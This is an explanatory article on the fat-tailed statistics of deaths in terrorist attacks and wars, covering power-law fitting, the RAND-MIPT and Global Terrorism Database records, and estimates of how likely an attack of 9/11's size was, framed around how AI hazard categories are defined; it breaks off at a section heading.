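# How deaths from terrorist and mass-casualty attacks are distributed, and what this means for AI hazard categories

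## What does it mean for attack death tolls to be fat-tailed?

Most terrorist attacks kill few people or nobody, and a very small number kill hundreds or thousands. The RAND-MIPT database, a worldwide record of terrorism that begins in 1968, held 28,445 attacks by June 2006. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, found that 9,101 of them had at least one recorded death. Those attacks killed 4.35 people each on average. The deadliest, in New York City on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749.

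The distribution of deaths per attack is fat-tailed, meaning that very large death tolls occur far more often than a normal (bell-shaped) or exponential curve would predict. The tail is the part of the distribution that contains these rare, large events. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers and lawmakers deciding which dangerous uses of AI to guard against can list hazards by weapon, such as biological or chemical agents, or by size of harm, such as a number of deaths. If some weapons are more likely than others to produce very large attacks, the two lists will contain different hazards.

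### Heights and cities

Human heights cluster around a typical value. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman compares the tallest man on record, at 272 cm, with the shortest, at 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. The average height of a few hundred adults describes other adults well, and adding one extremely tall person would barely change it.

City populations, by contrast, can differ by a factor of more than 150,000. New York had about 8 million inhabitants in the 2000 census, and Duffield, Virginia, the smallest American town according to the Guinness Book, had 52. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch tried to describe the 600 largest American cities with a normal curve cut off at its lower end. The cities averaged 165,719 inhabitants, and under that curve the largest should have been about the size of Indianapolis, which had 781,870. New York was about ten times that size. A power law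 fits all 600 cities closely, including New York, so New York doesn't need a separate explanation as an outlier.

The three researchers then imagined a country in which heights followed a power law with roughly the real average. Nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, while 180 million would be 17 cm tall. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, writes that someone measuring these people in random order would find long runs of short people and then, rarely, a person so tall that the average of everyone measured so far would jump.

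### The power law

A power law is a fat-tailed distribution in which the frequency of events of size x is proportional to x^−α. The tail exponent, α, sets how fast frequency falls as size grows, so a lower α means a fatter tail. The formula cannot hold down to zero, because x^−α grows without limit as x shrinks, and in practice few quantities follow it at small values. Researchers therefore choose a tail cut-off, x_min, and fit the curve only to events of that size or larger. If x_min is 10 deaths, an attack that kills three people is not used to estimate α.

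For most purposes the useful quantity is the share of tail events that are at least as large as some size x. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, obtain it by adding up the frequencies of all sizes from x upward:

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

At x = x_min the share is 1, since every event in the tail is at least that large. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

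log P(X ≥ x) = −(α − 1) × log(x / x_min)

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −(α − 1). On a chart where each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten, a power law shows as a straight line sloping downward, and a fatter tail as a shallower one. Normal and exponential curves bend downward ever more steeply on the same chart.

Small differences in α have large effects. A tenfold rise in size divides the share of events at least that large by 10^(α − 1). At α = 2.4, close to what researchers have estimated for deaths in terrorist attacks, events ten times as large are about 25 times rarer. At 2.5 they are about 32 times rarer, and at 1.5 only about 3 times. If α is 2.4, then of 10,000 attacks that each kill at least 10 people, about 400 kill at least 100 and about 16 kill at least 1,000. If α is 1.5, about 3,200 kill at least 100 and about 1,000 kill at least 1,000.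 Under an exponential curve that also put 400 of the attacks at 100 deaths or more, the chance of each attack killing at least 1,000 would be about one in 2.5 quadrillion.

The number of attacks falls by the same factor from 10 to 100 deaths as from 100 to 1,000. Newman proves that only a power law has this property, called scale invariance. Clauset and colleagues infer from it that severe attacks don't need a different kind of explanation from small ones. That inference goes somewhat beyond the mathematics, because events with quite different causes can fit one smooth curve.

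A straight line on logarithmic axes is also weaker evidence of a power law than it looks. A small sample from an exponential distribution can look roughly straight, and two other distributions can resemble a power law over a limited range. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of size follows a normal curve. A stretched exponential decays more slowly than an ordinary exponential. Both fall faster than a power law at extreme sizes, so the choice among the three matters most for attacks larger than any on record.

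Nor does a ruler laid along the points give a reliable α. Newman generated a million random numbers from a power law with α = 2.5 and fitted a line to their histogram by least squares, the standard textbook method. The answer came out at 2.26, with a stated error of only 0.02. Researchers now prefer maximum likelihood, which picks the α that would have made the observed data most probable:

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

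Here n is the number of events in the tail and the x_i are their sizes. (Because deaths come in whole numbers, a slightly different formula is needed when x_min is small.) The standard error is roughly (α − 1)/√n, so a short record leaves the tail very uncertain. With 25 attacks in the tail and an estimated α of 2.4, the standard error is 0.28. Within one standard error of the estimate, events ten times as large could be anywhere from 13 to 48 times rarer.

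Some papers report the extreme-value index, ξ, instead of α. The two are related by ξ = 1/(α − 1), so a higher ξ means a fatter tail. The maximum-likelihood formula above is equivalent to the Hill estimator, which estimates ξ as the average of ln(x_i / x_min) over the events in the tail.

### What a fat tail does to averages

For a power law with α above 2, the theoretical mean is x_min × (α − 1)/(α − 2). As α falls towards 2, the denominator approaches zero and the mean grows without limit. At α = 2 or below, the mean is infinite. The variance, the usual measure of spread, is infinite at α = 3 or below.

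| α | ξ | Events 10 times as large | Events 100 times as large | Theoretical mean, with x_min at 10 deaths | Theoretical variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 3 times rarer | 10 times rarer | infinite | infinite |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 10 times rarer | 100 times rarer | infinite | infinite |
| 2.4 | 0.71 | 25 times rarer | 630 times rarer | 35 deaths | infinite |
| 2.5 | 0.67 | 32 times rarer | 1,000 times rarer | 30 deaths | infinite |
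| 3.5 | 0.40 | 316 times rarer | 100,000 times rarer | 17 deaths | finite |

Newman explains that, in practice, an infinite mean makes the average swing widely from one sample to the next and occasionally take an enormous value, so one sample's average is a poor guide to the next's. The average of any actual list of attacks is still finite, and no attack can kill more people than there are. The largest event in a record of n events typically grows in proportion to n^(1/(α − 1)). At α = 1.5 that is n squared, so ten times as many events typically bring a largest event about a hundred times as large. Because the average includes that event, it keeps rising as more events are recorded.

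Terrorist attacks have an α a little under 2.5, which is in the range where the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. In the record of 9,101 deadly attacks, the mean is 4.35 deaths and the standard deviation is 31.6. Removing the New York attack alone lowers the mean only to 4.05 but cuts the standard deviation to about 13, as calculated from the published totals. An analyst working before September 2001 could have calculated the mean and standard deviation correctly and still had little idea how widely death tolls would vary in later years.

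### Richardson and the statistics of war

The idea that deadly violence follows such a curve comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of mathematical weather forecasting. He began compiling a list of deadly quarrels in about 1940 and, according to American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels*, continued until his death in 1953. In a 1948 paper on wars between 1820 and 1945, he argued that their sizes followed a power law and that new wars broke out at random at a constant average rate.

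Richardson's methods were crude by modern standards, so Clauset repeated the analysis on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, measuring each war's size by its battle deaths. A power law with α at 1.53 plausibly describes the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. When α is below 2, as it is here by a wide margin, the average doesn't settle as more wars are added. The Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths, dominates any total that includes it.

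Clauset used the same data to test whether the relative quiet after 1940 showed that the world had become more peaceful. Only five wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began between 1940 and 2003, compared with ten between 1914 and 1939. He simulated many histories in which the causes of war never changed, and 62 per cent of them contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the real one. He estimated that the quiet would have to last roughly another century to be strong evidence of a change. Terrorist attacks are far more frequent than wars, so evidence builds up faster, but a decade without a huge attack is still weak evidence that huge attacks have become less likely.

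In 2005, Clauset and Young applied Richardson's approach to terrorist attacks in *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* and found a power-law tail there too. Two years later, they and Gleditsch conjectured that the sizes of all deadly human conflicts follow power laws, and that the kind of conflict determines α and x_min. They called this Richardson's Law and based it on a handful of kinds of conflict. The value of α also depends on how size is measured. Newman, who measured wars by battle deaths per 10,000 inhabitants of the warring countries, estimated α at 1.80, while Clauset estimated it at 1.53.

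### What counts as one attack

For terrorism, the measurement problem starts earlier, with deciding which events to include. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, kept the original chronology behind the RAND-MIPT database, and the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT) took over its management in 1998. Clauset and colleagues summarise the database's definition of terrorism as any violent act intended to create fear for political purposes. Before 1998 the database covered mainly international attacks, in which attacker and target came from different countries, but domestic attacks make up a significant part of the later entries.

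START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, maintains the larger Global Terrorism Database (GTD). START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) reports more than 200,000 attacks from 1970 to June 2020, with 1993 missing because the original files were lost. According to Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database*, an attack qualifies if the perpetrators act intentionally, use or threaten violence, and are not agents of a state. It must also meet at least two of three further criteria, one of which is that the act falls outside legitimate warfare. START deliberately chose broad criteria and lets users filter the results. It flags cases that its analysts suspect were insurgency, ordinary crime, fighting between or within groups, or unintended.

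The GTD's broader inclusion criteria change the tail of the distribution as well as the total number of events. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, counted 13,274 deadly events in RAND-MIPT for 1968–2007 and 38,255 in the GTD for 1970–2007. The second-largest event in the GTD, after 11 September, is a massacre of 1,180 Tutsi refugees in Rwanda in April 1994. RAND-MIPT omits that massacre, so its second-largest event is the truck bombing at Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, which killed about 500 people. START, which maintains the GTD, warns against comparing it directly with other databases.

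Datasets also differ in what they count as one attack. An event in RAND-MIPT is an attack on a single target in a single city on a single day, so 11 September 2001 appears as three events, in New York, Washington and Shanksville, Pennsylvania. Johnston's Archive's *Selected terrorist attacks and related incidents worldwide*, a smaller private compilation, treats coordinated attacks on one day as a single incident. If bombers hit four stations on one morning and killed 30 people at each, the first rule would give four events with 30 deaths each, and the second would give one event with 120. Splitting coordinated attacks into separate events therefore tends to thin the tail.

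Another difficulty with the GTD is that news reports sometimes give only a combined toll for several attacks. START used to divide these totals equally among the attacks, which left fractions of a death in the data, and Clauset and Woodard had to recombine the divided tolls before fitting a curve. Since 2017, START's analysts have used their judgement to assign whole numbers instead.

Severity can also mean either deaths or casualties, which are deaths plus injuries. The New York attack is the largest event in RAND-MIPT by deaths, but the car bombing in Nairobi, Kenya, on 7 August 1998 ranks above it by casualties, with more than 5,200 people killed or injured. Clauset and Young defined severity as casualties in 2005, while the 2007 study fitted deaths, injuries and their sum separately. Injury counts are less reliable than death counts. Until 2017 the GTD had no figure for people injured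 in New York on 11 September, and its current figure is an estimate that draws on records of the victims' compensation fund.

Death tolls also get revised, though by less. The New York figure is 2,823 in the 2005 paper, 2,749 in the 2007 paper and 2,763 in the version of the GTD that Clauset and Woodard used. A 3 per cent discrepancy in one event hardly affects α, because α depends on the logarithms of event sizes.

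## What do the records of terrorist attacks show?

In the RAND-MIPT database, attacks that kill about ten people or more approximately follow a power law with α near 2.4. Since 2005, every fit to the whole record has given a fat tail, but the tail's shape is much less certain. A log-normal fits the RAND-MIPT data about as well as a power law does, and the larger GTD gives a thinner tail and a poorer fit.

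### Why a straight line proves little

Researchers used to identify power laws by plotting data on logarithmic axes, looking for a straight line and measuring its slope. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman trace this practice to the economist Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth in the late nineteenth century, and they show that it can mislead. They drew 100 values each from a power law with an exponent (α) of 2.5, a log-normal distribution and an exponential distribution, with every value at least 15. All three samples look roughly straight on logarithmic axes, and a reader could easily mistake them for three power laws with different exponents.

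The three curves differ most at the far right of the chart, where a sample has the fewest points. If α is 2.4 and the tail starts at 10 deaths, a record of 100 attacks in the tail will typically include about four that killed 100 people or more, which is too few to tell whether the line bends. Logarithmic axes also make errors look small. A curve that overstates the number of large attacks by 50% is too high by less than a fifth of the distance between one power of ten and the next.

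### How researchers fit and test the curve

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman set out a procedure to replace fitting a straight line to a log-log plot. The analyst estimates the exponent α, chooses the lower cutoff x_min, tests whether the power law is plausible, and compares it with other distributions.

For any given x_min, maximum likelihood supplies the estimate of α. Deaths come in whole numbers, so the probability that a tail event kills exactly x people is

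P(x) = x^−α / ζ(α, x_min)

where ζ(α, x_min) is the sum of k^−α over every whole number k from x_min upward. Dividing by that sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. A computer then searches for the α that maximises

L(α) = −n ln ζ(α, x_min) − α Σ ln x_i

which is the logarithm of the probability of the death tolls actually observed. When x_min is about 6 or more, a simpler formula is accurate to about 1 per cent:

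α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / (x_min − ½))

The correction for whole numbers matters most when the tail starts at very small tolls. In a test on 10,000 whole numbers drawn from a power law with α = 2.5 and x_min = 1, the whole-number method estimated α at 2.49, while the formula for continuous quantities estimated it at 4.46. Both methods produce a value of α for any list of numbers, even human heights, without showing whether a power law fits the data.

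Choosing x_min involves a trade-off. If it is too low, the fit includes small events that don't follow the power law, and α comes out wrong. If it is too high, the analyst throws away good data. The procedure tries each possible x_min in turn, estimates α from the events of that size or larger, and measures how far the fitted curve lies from the data. The measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance:

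D = max |S(x) − P(x)|

Here S(x) is the share of real tail events up to size x, P(x) is the share that the fitted curve predicts, and D is the widest gap between them at any size. For example, with α at 2.4 and x_min at 10, a power law predicts that 21 per cent of tail events kill at least 30 people. If 25 per cent of real tail events did, the gap at that size is 4 percentage points. The analyst chooses the x_min that gives the smallest D. In simulations that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman designed to be difficult, the method needed about 1,000 tail events to work well. The terrorism studies have had about 500 to 1,000, so their values of x_min are somewhat uncertain.

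The best-fitting power law may still fit badly. To check, the analyst generates a thousand or more artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above x_min and resemble the real data below it. The analyst then fits a power law to each artificial data set and measures how far the data lie from that fit. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that lie further from their fits than the real data do from theirs. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A high p-value therefore supports the power law, although the test is too easy to pass with small samples. In their simulations, samples of 100 values or fewer from log-normal and exponential distributions also passed on average.

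The last step is a likelihood-ratio test. The analyst calculates how probable the observed death tolls are under the power law and under a rival curve, then takes the logarithm of the ratio. A positive result favours the power law and a negative one favours the rival. Because the result also depends on chance, Vuong's method estimates how much it would vary between samples and gives a p-value for its sign. In this test, a high p-value means the data do not clearly favour either curve. When Clauset, Shalizi and Newman tried the test on artificial data and accepted only results with a low p-value, it picked the wrong curve a few times in a thousand.

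### Results for the whole record

Clauset and Young published the first fit in 2005, using a version of the RAND-MIPT database with 19,907 attacks. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch repeated the work in 2007 on a longer record, and Clauset and Woodard fitted both RAND-MIPT and the GTD in 2013. The table gives their results for deaths.

| Year of study | Database and period | α | x_min | p-value of the fit | Events 10 times as large |
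|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | RAND-MIPT, 1968–2004 | 2.21 ± 0.06 | 8 | 0.63 | 16 times rarer |
| 2007 | RAND-MIPT, 1968–June 2006 | 2.38 ± 0.06 | 12 | 0.94 | 24 times rarer |
| 2013 | RAND-MIPT, 1968–2007 | 2.4 ± 0.1 | 10 | 0.40 | 25 times rarer |
| 2013 | GTD, 1970–2007 | 2.91 ± 0.22 | 39 | below 0.1 | 81 times rarer |

The 2007 estimate uses the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people, about 6 per cent of the 9,101 deadly attacks in the database. The 2013 estimate for RAND-MIPT uses the 994 attacks that killed at least 10 people, out of 13,274. The 2007 exponent for deaths and injuries combined was similar, at 2.48 for attacks that killed or injured at least 47 people. For injuries alone, it was 2.46 above a cut-off of 55, but the fit was weaker.

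The p-values in the first two rows are probably too high. The 2005 and 2007 papers describe simulating data from the fitted curve but don't mention refitting the curve to each artificial record, a step Clauset, Shalizi and Newman later called crucial. Without refitting, the artificial records lie further from the curve than they should, which makes the real record appear to fit better. So the drop from 0.94 to 0.40 doesn't show that the fit got worse as the record grew, and 0.40 is still well above 0.1.

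Part of the rise in α after 2005 may come from where each fit starts. Clauset and Woodard fitted 10,000 new records, each made by drawing attacks at random from the real one, with repeats allowed. In 48 per cent of them, the fit started at an x_min of 9 or 10. In another 15 per cent it started at 4 or 5, and α in those records averaged 2.21, the same value as in 2005. A perfect power law would give roughly the same α from either starting point. Clauset and Woodard attribute the difference to a slight bend in the data, which they think may come from combining several kinds of attack in one distribution.

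The power law fails below about ten deaths. If it held from one death upward with α = 2.4, 4.0 per cent of deadly attacks would kill at least 10 people, but in the RAND-MIPT data 7.5 per cent do. An analyst who fitted a single power law to every deadly attack would therefore underestimate the chance of a very large one.

Although the RAND-MIPT record spans forty years, attacks before 1998 make up only 12 per cent of its deadly attacks. The database has 180 deadly attacks for 1999 and 3,555 for 2006, and about four-fifths of the 2006 attacks took place in Iraq or Afghanistan. An α of 2.4 therefore mainly describes ten years in which two wars produced a large share of the attacks.

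### Power law or log-normal?

Clauset and Young tested the log-normal distribution in 2005 and rejected it, with p-values below 0.05 in every case. The 2007 study reported the same result and called it convincing. But the 2005 paper cautioned that such tests are sensitive to the number and range of observations, and the appendix to the 2007 paper noted that several fat-tailed curves can be statistically indistinguishable when the data cover only a few powers of ten.

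Later likelihood-ratio tests by Clauset and Woodard did not uphold this rejection. Comparing the power law with the log-normal gave a value of −0.278, which very slightly favours the log-normal (p = 0.78). Comparing the power law with the stretched exponential gave 0.772, which favours the power law (p = 0.44). Neither difference is statistically significant, so all three curves are plausible descriptions of attacks with at least ten deaths.

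The early studies tested the log-normal by itself, checking whether the attacks could plausibly have come from it. The later likelihood-ratio test compares two curves directly on the same tail events, so it is better for judging which one describes large attacks. Anyone who cites the 2007 paper as proof that terrorist attacks follow a power law and not a log-normal is relying on a result that its lead author has since abandoned.

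A log-normal can imitate a power law because its steepness changes slowly. In a log-normal, the frequency of events of size x is proportional to

(1/x) × exp(−(ln x − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of size. On logarithmic axes, the slope of this curve at size x is −(1 + (ln x − μ)/σ²). The expression in the outer brackets acts as a local value of α, and each tenfold rise in size adds 2.3/σ² to it. If σ is 3, for example, that is about 0.26 per tenfold rise. Between 10 deaths and 500, roughly the toll of the second-largest attack in RAND-MIPT, the local α would rise by only about 0.4.

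A bend that gentle is hard to detect with so few large attacks. If α is 2.4, only about 40 of the 994 tail events should have killed 100 people or more, and an α estimated from 40 events has a standard error of about 0.22.

The two curves differ for the largest attacks. Clauset and Woodard's fitted power law gives each deadly attack a probability of about 27 in a million of killing at least 2,749 people, the toll in New York on 11 September 2001. Their log-normal gives about 9 in a million. The ratio between the two probabilities grows at higher death tolls.

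### The Global Terrorism Database

The power law fails the goodness-of-fit test on the GTD, which holds nearly three times as many deadly attacks as RAND-MIPT. The best fit starts at 39 deaths, and its p-value is below the 0.1 threshold used in Clauset and Woodard's method.

Clauset and Woodard suggest that rounding explains the low p-value. The database contains far more attacks with exactly 10, 20, 100 or 200 deaths than a power law predicts, presumably because news reports give round figures when nobody has an exact count. Each cluster makes a small step in the observed distribution, and with so many events even small steps are statistically significant. This explanation is reasonable, but they offer it only as a possibility, and a tail that isn't a power law would also produce a low p-value.

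The GTD's value of α is also unstable. When Clauset and Woodard re-estimated it on randomly resampled versions of the database, most of the estimates clustered around 2.4 and the rest around 2.93. They find it reassuring that the larger cluster agrees with RAND-MIPT.

The same numbers also give a reason not to treat 2.4 as a constant that will hold at any death toll. In RAND-MIPT, fits that start at 4 or 5 deaths give α near 2.2, and fits that start at 9 or 10 give about 2.4. In the GTD, the fit that starts at 39 deaths gives 2.9. If α rises whenever the fit starts higher, the curve gets steeper with size, as a log-normal would. The comparison is loose, because the two databases define terrorism differently and the standard error on the GTD figure is large.

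The difference between the two exponents matters more as attacks get larger. Attacks a hundred times as large are about 630 times rarer if α is 2.4, and about 6,600 times rarer if α is 2.91.

Two smaller databases have given similar results. Clauset and Young used 1,417 attacks from 1980 to 2002 recorded by the International Policy Institute for Counter-Terrorism. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch used ITERATE, a database of attacks that involve people from at least two countries. Neither paper gives the numbers for these results, and all these databases record many of the same attacks, so the agreement is only weak support.

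### Changes over time

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch divided the RAND-MIPT record into overlapping two-year windows and fitted each one separately. α stayed around 2 for the first thirty years, then rose to about 2.5 after 1998 and showed no further trend. Taken at face value, this rise means the tail became thinner in 1998.

But the database also changed management in 1998, and its compilers began to include many more domestic attacks. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch think that the lack of domestic attacks in the earlier years may have made large events look more common than they were. Clauset and Woodard use the years before 1998 as a stand-in for international terrorism and estimate α at 1.92, with the fit starting at a single death. Nobody can check this directly within the database, because the entries after 1998 aren't labelled as domestic or international.

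International attacks may well have a fatter tail, but two other explanations are hard to rule out. Terrorism may have changed in the late 1990s, and the early compilers may have missed small attacks. In a fit that starts at one death, each missing single-death attack lowers α and makes the tail look fatter.

The starting point of the fit also affects this comparison. In 2005, Clauset and Young split the record at 1998 and found almost no change: α was 1.92 before and 2.00 after. Those two fits began at one death and two deaths. Their estimate for the whole period, 2.21, came from a fit that began at eight deaths. It is higher than the other two, which would be odd if all three fits covered the same range of sizes.

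The evidence for stability within the later period is better. Between 1998 and 2007, the number of deadly attacks per year varied by a factor of 20, but the share that killed at least 10 people stayed roughly constant, averaging 8.3 per cent. Leaving out Iraq and Afghanistan lowers the average only to 7.3 per cent.

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch also argued that the frequency of the most severe attacks had barely changed in thirty years. The average gap between tail events was 6.9 days from 1977 to 1997 and 5.3 days from 1998 to 2006, a small difference given how much the gaps varied. However, they counted any attack above the x_min for its two-year window as a tail event, and x_min rose in the later years. If attacks above a rising threshold stayed as frequent, attacks above any fixed number of deaths must have become more frequent.

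### Countries and conflicts

The largest difference between groups of countries is between members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of which are rich, and the rest of the world. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch measured severity here in casualties. For 1,244 attacks in OECD countries, α was 2.02 above a cut-off of 13 casualties. For 9,634 attacks elsewhere, it was 2.51 above a cut-off of 47. An attack with ten times as many casualties was thus about 10 times rarer in OECD countries and about 32 times rarer elsewhere. The earlier paper by Clauset and Young found an even wider difference between the G7, a group of seven large industrial economies, where α was 1.71, and all other countries, where it was 2.5.

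The difference is more than four times its standard error, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The difference also doesn't depend on a few bad entries. The largest OECD event is the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, with 5,012 recorded casualties, a figure that Clauset, Young and Gleditsch consider too high. Reducing that figure to a fifth would change α by only about 0.01.

The cause of the difference is less clear. Clauset and Young suggested that small groups in industrial countries may have access to more destructive technology. In their 2007 paper, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch considered that a weak explanation by itself, because the attacks are so unevenly spread. Eight of the 30 OECD members account for 84 per cent of the attacks, and Turkey had 335 while the United States had 93. They concluded that politics must matter as well.

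The difference between rich and poor countries may also partly reflect the one between the two periods. Most deadly attacks after 1998 took place outside the OECD, many of them in Iraq, so the OECD group may contain a larger share of older, mainly international attacks.

The OECD result is also less stable for deaths than for casualties. Clauset and Woodard found that the frequency of OECD attacks falls more slowly with the number of deaths above ten deaths than below, the opposite of the bend in the worldwide data. Their estimate of the chance of an attack the size of 11 September in these countries changed by a factor of eight depending on whether they let the procedure choose x_min or fixed it at 10.

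Other researchers have looked for a single exponent that holds everywhere. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch report that in 2005 Johnson, Spagat and colleagues fitted power laws to violence in Colombia and Iraq and claimed that both conflicts were moving towards an α of 2.5. A year later, Johnson's group extended the claim to Afghanistan, Indonesia, Israel, Northern Ireland, the Casamance region of Senegal and terrorism worldwide. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch point out that the group did not test how well the curves fitted in the 2005 work, and they doubt that one exponent can be universal when their own estimates vary so much by country and by type of weapon. Their doubt is reasonable, because a worldwide average near 2.4 is compatible with a wide range of values in separate conflicts.

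### Newer models

Researchers have since tried models that drop some of the simplifications behind these fits, such as the tail cut-off, which leaves most attacks out of the estimate. About 61 per cent of the GTD's attacks up to 2007 have no recorded deaths, and many others killed only a few people. Ahmad and Hussain (2025), in *Flexible model for varying levels of zeros and outliers in count data*, use a single curve for the whole range, including zero. Its tail is a power law, with the share of attacks with at least k deaths falling in proportion to k^(−1/γ). The parameter γ plays the same role as the extreme-value index ξ. Other parameters control the shape at small sizes, and nobody has to choose an x_min.

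They compared this model with the negative binomial, a standard curve for counts whose tail falls off roughly exponentially, and applied both to GTD death counts from Afghanistan. They report that their model always fits better, but in their own simulations the negative binomial did slightly better, as expected, when the artificial data came from a plain negative binomial with no extra zeros or outliers. In the other simulations, the outliers were random numbers between 30 and 89, far smaller relative to the rest of the data than the death tolls of the largest terrorist attacks are. Because the negative binomial has a thin tail, the better fit of their model is further evidence of a fat tail, but it doesn't help to choose between a power law and a log-normal.

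Clauset, Young and Gleditsch had already used a negative binomial regression to predict deaths per attack, and it did badly. Li had built the model to predict the number of terrorist attacks from a country's politics and economy. It predicted fewer than 10 deaths for every deadly attack, but the deadliest killed 2,749 people. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a regression predicts the average toll under given conditions, and averages vary less than single attacks. Even so, almost none of the factors in the model had a detectable relation to how many people an attack killed.

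The fits also treat attacks as independent of one another, which everyone involved accepts is untrue. Attacks come in campaigns. Ross and Markwick (2026), in *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process*, model this directly with a method that seismologists also use for aftershocks. The rate of extreme events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + κ Σ h(t − t_i)

where μ is a constant background rate and the sum runs over all earlier extreme events. Each past event raises the rate for a while. The number κ sets how many further events it triggers on average, and the function h sets how the effect is spread over the following days. For severity, Ross and Markwick use the generalised Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an extreme event exceeds the threshold by more than z is

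(1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

When ξ, the extreme-value index, is positive, the distribution becomes a power law at large sizes. The scale σ can differ between clusters of events, which allows some waves of violence to be deadlier than others.

They applied the model to RAND data from 1968 to 2009, adding up all deaths worldwide on each day and treating the deadliest 5 per cent of days as extreme. Because a single day may include several attacks, their results aren't directly comparable with an α for single attacks. They fitted the model to the earlier years and tested its predictions on the last five.

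A version that learned the shape of h from the data gave the final five years about 380 times the probability given by a version in which each event's effect decayed exponentially. Both versions assume that extreme days trigger further ones, so the comparison doesn't test whether extreme days cluster.

Letting severity differ between clusters helped much less. It improved the score for severity by 0.41 on a logarithmic scale, whereas Ross and Markwick found improvements of between 9 and 15 when they analysed share prices, market volatility and wind speeds in the same way. Knowing which cluster an extreme day belongs to therefore helps little in predicting how severe it will be. This mildly supports fitting a single curve to attacks from many campaigns, even though the attacks cluster in time.

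Ross and Markwick's fitted tail for terrorism is fat, much fatter than the tails for their other three subjects. The model's 90 per cent range for the deadliest day in the final five years was 194 to 2,464 deaths above the threshold, and the actual figure was 484. If anything, their method leans towards thinner tails, because they assumed before seeing the data that ξ was probably within 0.2 of zero, whereas an α of 2.4 corresponds to a ξ of 0.71.

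## Was 11 September 2001 a statistical outlier, and could such attacks be forecast?

The attack on New York killed more than five times as many people as the next-largest attack in the RAND-MIPT database. Even so, by fitting a curve to the other attacks, Clauset and Woodard estimated an 11 to 35 per cent chance of at least one attack of that size between 1968 and 2007, which they consider too high to call it an outlier. Other statisticians got much lower figures by fitting only the very largest attacks. Forecasts of another such attack depend mainly on the total number of future attacks, and one decade is too short to test them well.

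### A simple estimate

Three numbers are enough for a rough answer. In RAND-MIPT, 994 attacks killed at least 10 people, α is 2.4, and the New York attack killed 2,749. Under the power law, the chance that any one of the 994 kills at least 2,749 people is

P(X ≥ 2,749) = (2,749 / 10)^−(2.4 − 1) = 0.000385

or about 1 in 2,600. Multiplying by 994 gives an expected 0.38 attacks of that size in forty years. When many independent events each have a small chance of happening, the chance that none happens is close to e raised to minus the expected number. The chance of at least one is therefore

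1 − e^−0.38 = 0.32

or 32 per cent. The starting point matters here too. A power law that runs from a single death upward, applied to all 13,274 deadly attacks, gives only 18 per cent, because it predicts too few attacks with more than ten deaths.

*Rare Events* (2009), a report to the US Department of Defense by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, contains a similar calculation. JASON took α = 2.38 from the 2007 study and read the height of the curve from a published graph, because the study didn't state it. This gave 0.257 expected attacks as large as 11 September between 1968 and mid-2006, or a 23 per cent chance of at least one. Clauset and Woodard think JASON got the height slightly wrong, but the difference between 23 and 32 per cent is small compared with the other uncertainties.

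### Allowing for uncertainty in the curve

The simple estimate treats α and x_min as if they were known exactly. Clauset and Woodard's full method allows for error in both:

1. Remove the New York attack from the record, so that it cannot influence the curve used to judge it.
2. Draw a new record of the same length at random from the remaining attacks, with repeats allowed. Statisticians call this a bootstrap.
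3. Fit the tail to the new record and count the attacks in it, n_tail.
4. Calculate ρ = 1 − F(2,749)^(n_tail + 1), where F(x) is the share of tail attacks that kill fewer than x people under the fitted curve. This is the chance that at least one attack in the tail kills 2,749 people or more. The extra 1 puts back the attack removed at the start.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and average the values of ρ.

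The spread of the 10,000 values also gives a 90 per cent interval. Clauset and Woodard ran the procedure twice with a power law, once with x_min fixed at 10 and once with x_min chosen separately for each new record. They then ran it with the two alternative curves.

| Curve | Chance per million deadly attacks | Chance of at least one, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, x_min fixed at 10 | 27 | 30% | 20–41% |
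| Power law, x_min re-estimated | 35 | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential, x_min fixed at 10 | 16 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal, x_min fixed at 10 | 9 | 11% | 6–17% |

Re-estimating x_min widens the interval because in some of the new records the tail starts at 4 or 5 deaths and has a lower α. Clauset and Woodard chose not to average the models because an average would hide how much the models' estimates differ.

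The estimate from the GTD for 1970–2007 is 53 per cent, with an interval from 12 to 85 per cent. This is higher than the RAND-MIPT figure even though the best fit to the GTD has a thinner tail. One reason is that the GTD contains nearly three times as many deadly attacks, each of which could have been very large.

Dividing the record can produce inconsistent estimates. The estimated probability of an attack as deadly as 11 September is 35 per cent for the whole record but 48 per cent for international terrorism, using attacks before 1998 as a proxy. Both cannot be right, because the whole record includes every international attack and so its probability must be at least as high. The two uncertainty intervals overlap, and Clauset and Woodard advise relying on the full data. When they fitted each type of weapon separately, the combined estimate rose to 56 per cent.

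### What "not an outlier" means

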